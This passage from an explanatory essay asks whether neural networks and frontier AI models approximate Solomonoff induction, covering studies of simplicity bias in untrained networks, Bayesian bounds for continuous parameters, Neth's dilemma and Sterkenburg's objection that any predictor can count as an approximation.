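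Grau-Moya and colleagues used several architectures, including transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They concluded that data from a universal machine can teach networks general strategies for prediction. Two projects extended this idea in 2026. Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, under which the best hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

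Ebtekar and colleagues, who present this work as support for their view, also point out a gap in the argument. There are about 10^77 sequences of 256 bits, and no network can train on more than a tiny fraction of them. By the no-free-lunch theorem, doing well on that fraction is compatible with any behaviour on the rest. When the networks predict unseen sequences well, this must be partly due to a bias they had before training.

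### The bias of untrained networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used networks that compute Boolean functions, which return 0 or 1 for each combination of 0s and 1s in the input. With seven inputs there are 128 combinations, and therefore 2^128 functions. They repeatedly chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Each function's frequency in these samples gave its probability under the network's prior.

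Mingard and colleagues compared these probabilities with a measure of simplicity from the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which looks for repeated stretches in the list of 128 outputs. As Sterkenburg reports, the probability of a function roughly tracked 2 to the power of minus this complexity, so a function whose description is 20 bits shorter turns up about a million times as often. The pattern hardly changed with the distribution of the random parameters, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. They also adjusted some networks to weaken the bias, and these networks generalised worse when the target function was simple.

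The experiment is good evidence that these networks favour simple functions and that this preference helps them learn structured data. Mingard and colleagues go further and see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, because both include every hypothesis and favour simple ones exponentially. Sterkenburg doubts that treating this prior as a stand-in for "the" universal one is useful or even meaningful. He thinks identifying a particular bias is only the first step in explaining when it works.

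The small size of the experiment supports him, because a 100-bit translator between reference machines leaves room to rearrange nearly the whole ranking of lists that are only 128 bits long. Lempel–Ziv compression also misses patterns that a short program can generate, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. Calling the network's prior universal therefore adds little to the finding that it favours lists with repeated stretches.

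### Continuous parameters

Networks have continuous parameters, whereas M is a sum over separate programs. Troiani and Murfet connect the two with the machine described earlier, which imitates a Bayesian who is uncertain about such parameters. One of their examples has two parameters between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and gives each bit a probability of (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16 of being 1. The machine works like this:

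1. For the first bit, it uses the parameters at the centre of the square.
2. Before the second bit, it picks one of the four quadrants at random and moves to the centre of that quadrant.
3. Before the third bit, it divides the region twice more, which leaves one of 64 cells.
4. It continues in this way, dividing the cell further whenever the next bit requires more precision.

The machine uses cells small enough that rounding the parameters changes the log probability of bit t by at most 1/t². The total error is then at most π²/6 regardless of the data's length, so one machine works for all lengths.

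For independent data, and under some further conditions, M's total loss is then at most

(loss of the best parameters) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number that also depends on the geometry of the best parameters. Suppose a model gives a 1 with probability 1/2 + w₁w₂/4, both parameters range from −1 to 1, and the data are fair coin flips. Every pair with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 fits perfectly, so the best parameters form a cross instead of a single point. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas an ordinary two-parameter model has λ = 1 and m = 1. After a million flips, the terms that grow with n come to about 6 bits for the cross and 20 for the ordinary model.

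This theorem strengthens the case for using the universal prior as a standard, because it shows that M does about as well as a large family of Bayesian models with continuous parameters. But it doesn't imply that any network does as well as M. The formula is only an upper bound on M's loss, and it is sometimes loose. For example, a fair coin has a very short program, so M's regret against it stays below a constant instead of growing with log n. The theorem also applies to a Bayesian average over all parameters, while ordinary training produces a single set of them.

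### Neth's dilemma

Neth's dilemma applies to all these attempts: the convergence that was meant to make the choice of machine harmless can fail for computable approximations.

Two simplified versions of the universal prior can keep making different predictions no matter how much data they receive. Mixtures of prediction trees are a simple example. Suppose the data repeat a block of thirty-nine 0s followed by a 1. Trees that look back at most five bits can't distinguish positions within a long run of 0s, so after five 0s their mixture's probability for a 1 settles at about 1/35. A mixture of trees that look back up to fifty bits learns to predict every bit almost perfectly.

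The speed prior partly avoids the dilemma. If two reference machines can simulate each other without too much slowdown, as ordinary ones can, the speed priors based on them differ in total loss by at most a constant plus a multiple of log n. If an efficient program can sample from the data source, the average squared error of both priors tends to zero, so their predictions grow closer on average. This assumption is stronger than computability. If the source needs exponential time, the bounds no longer imply any agreement.

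Someone who keeps M as her official prior and treats the approximation as a calculating tool still has to act on the values calculated so far. M's convergence theorem doesn't apply to those values.

### Can any method count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg's own objection is that any computable predictor can count as an approximation of the universal prior. For example, one predictor gives every bit a 90 per cent probability of being 1, whatever came before. One can build a universal machine that prints bits with this bias if its program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine waits for a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Approximating this machine's prior by stopping each program after a billion steps gives exactly the 90 per cent predictor. The same construction works for every computable predictor, so the history of machine learning could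 be described as "approximating Solomonoff induction" whatever methods researchers had invented.

Sterkenburg finds the idea almost as weak when it is treated as advice for researchers. They would need to know which universal prior to approximate and which approximations work better in the short term, and the theory of universal reliability covers neither. The remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether anyone needed "all this math" to reach it.

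The objection is much weaker if the machine and the time limit are fixed in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when they chose how to generate their training data. In principle, one can then measure the difference in log loss between a network and the time-limited prior on that machine, and the 90 per cent predictor would do badly on such a test. But a claim of this kind concerns a bias towards the outputs of one particular machine, and the theorems about universal priors don't imply that this bias suits text, images or anything else a network might have to predict.

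### Do frontier models come close?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is "not a practical algorithm", but see evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate it". They reject one popular argument for this, that neural networks can approximate any function, because histograms can too. This ability therefore can't explain why networks generalise well. A network also needs a bias towards the right functions, and Ebtekar and colleagues point to several possible sources of one.

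One possible source of a preference for simple functions in neural networks is the number of parameter settings that produce each function. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible settings. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find such a function. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, and a circuit with memory and a loop can act as a universal computer, so this might lead to a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends that far, and what it means for training methods used in practice.

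Jacot (2026) suggests another source. In one common type of network, a certain measure of the size of the parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't yet clear whether ordinary training keeps this measure small.

The remaining evidence concerns language models, which can learn a new pattern from examples in their input without changing their parameters. Some researchers argue that this resembles Bayesian inference, and Wan and Mei (2025) argue that it resembles Solomonoff induction in particular. In theory, transformers that write out intermediate steps can also carry out any computation. But a system that can run every program does not necessarily give short ones more weight, as the histogram example suggests.

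There is reasonable evidence that networks favour simple functions, in several senses of "simple", but none of it measures how far a frontier model's predictions are from those of a universal prior on a stated machine. Until someone measures this, Sterkenburg's objection applies to the general claim. Ebtekar and colleagues would choose a machine with access to all the information available to the learner, but a prior that draws on everything a laboratory has stored would be even harder to compare with a model.

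They also concede that their standard leaves out computing time. With unlimited time to search for good predictors, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". So they recommend the regret bound as a target mainly for systems with far more computing power than the predictors they have to match, and suggest that future work study limits on time. They also want researchers to find out how close to universal the bias of successful architectures is before training. Mingard and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but only on functions with seven inputs.
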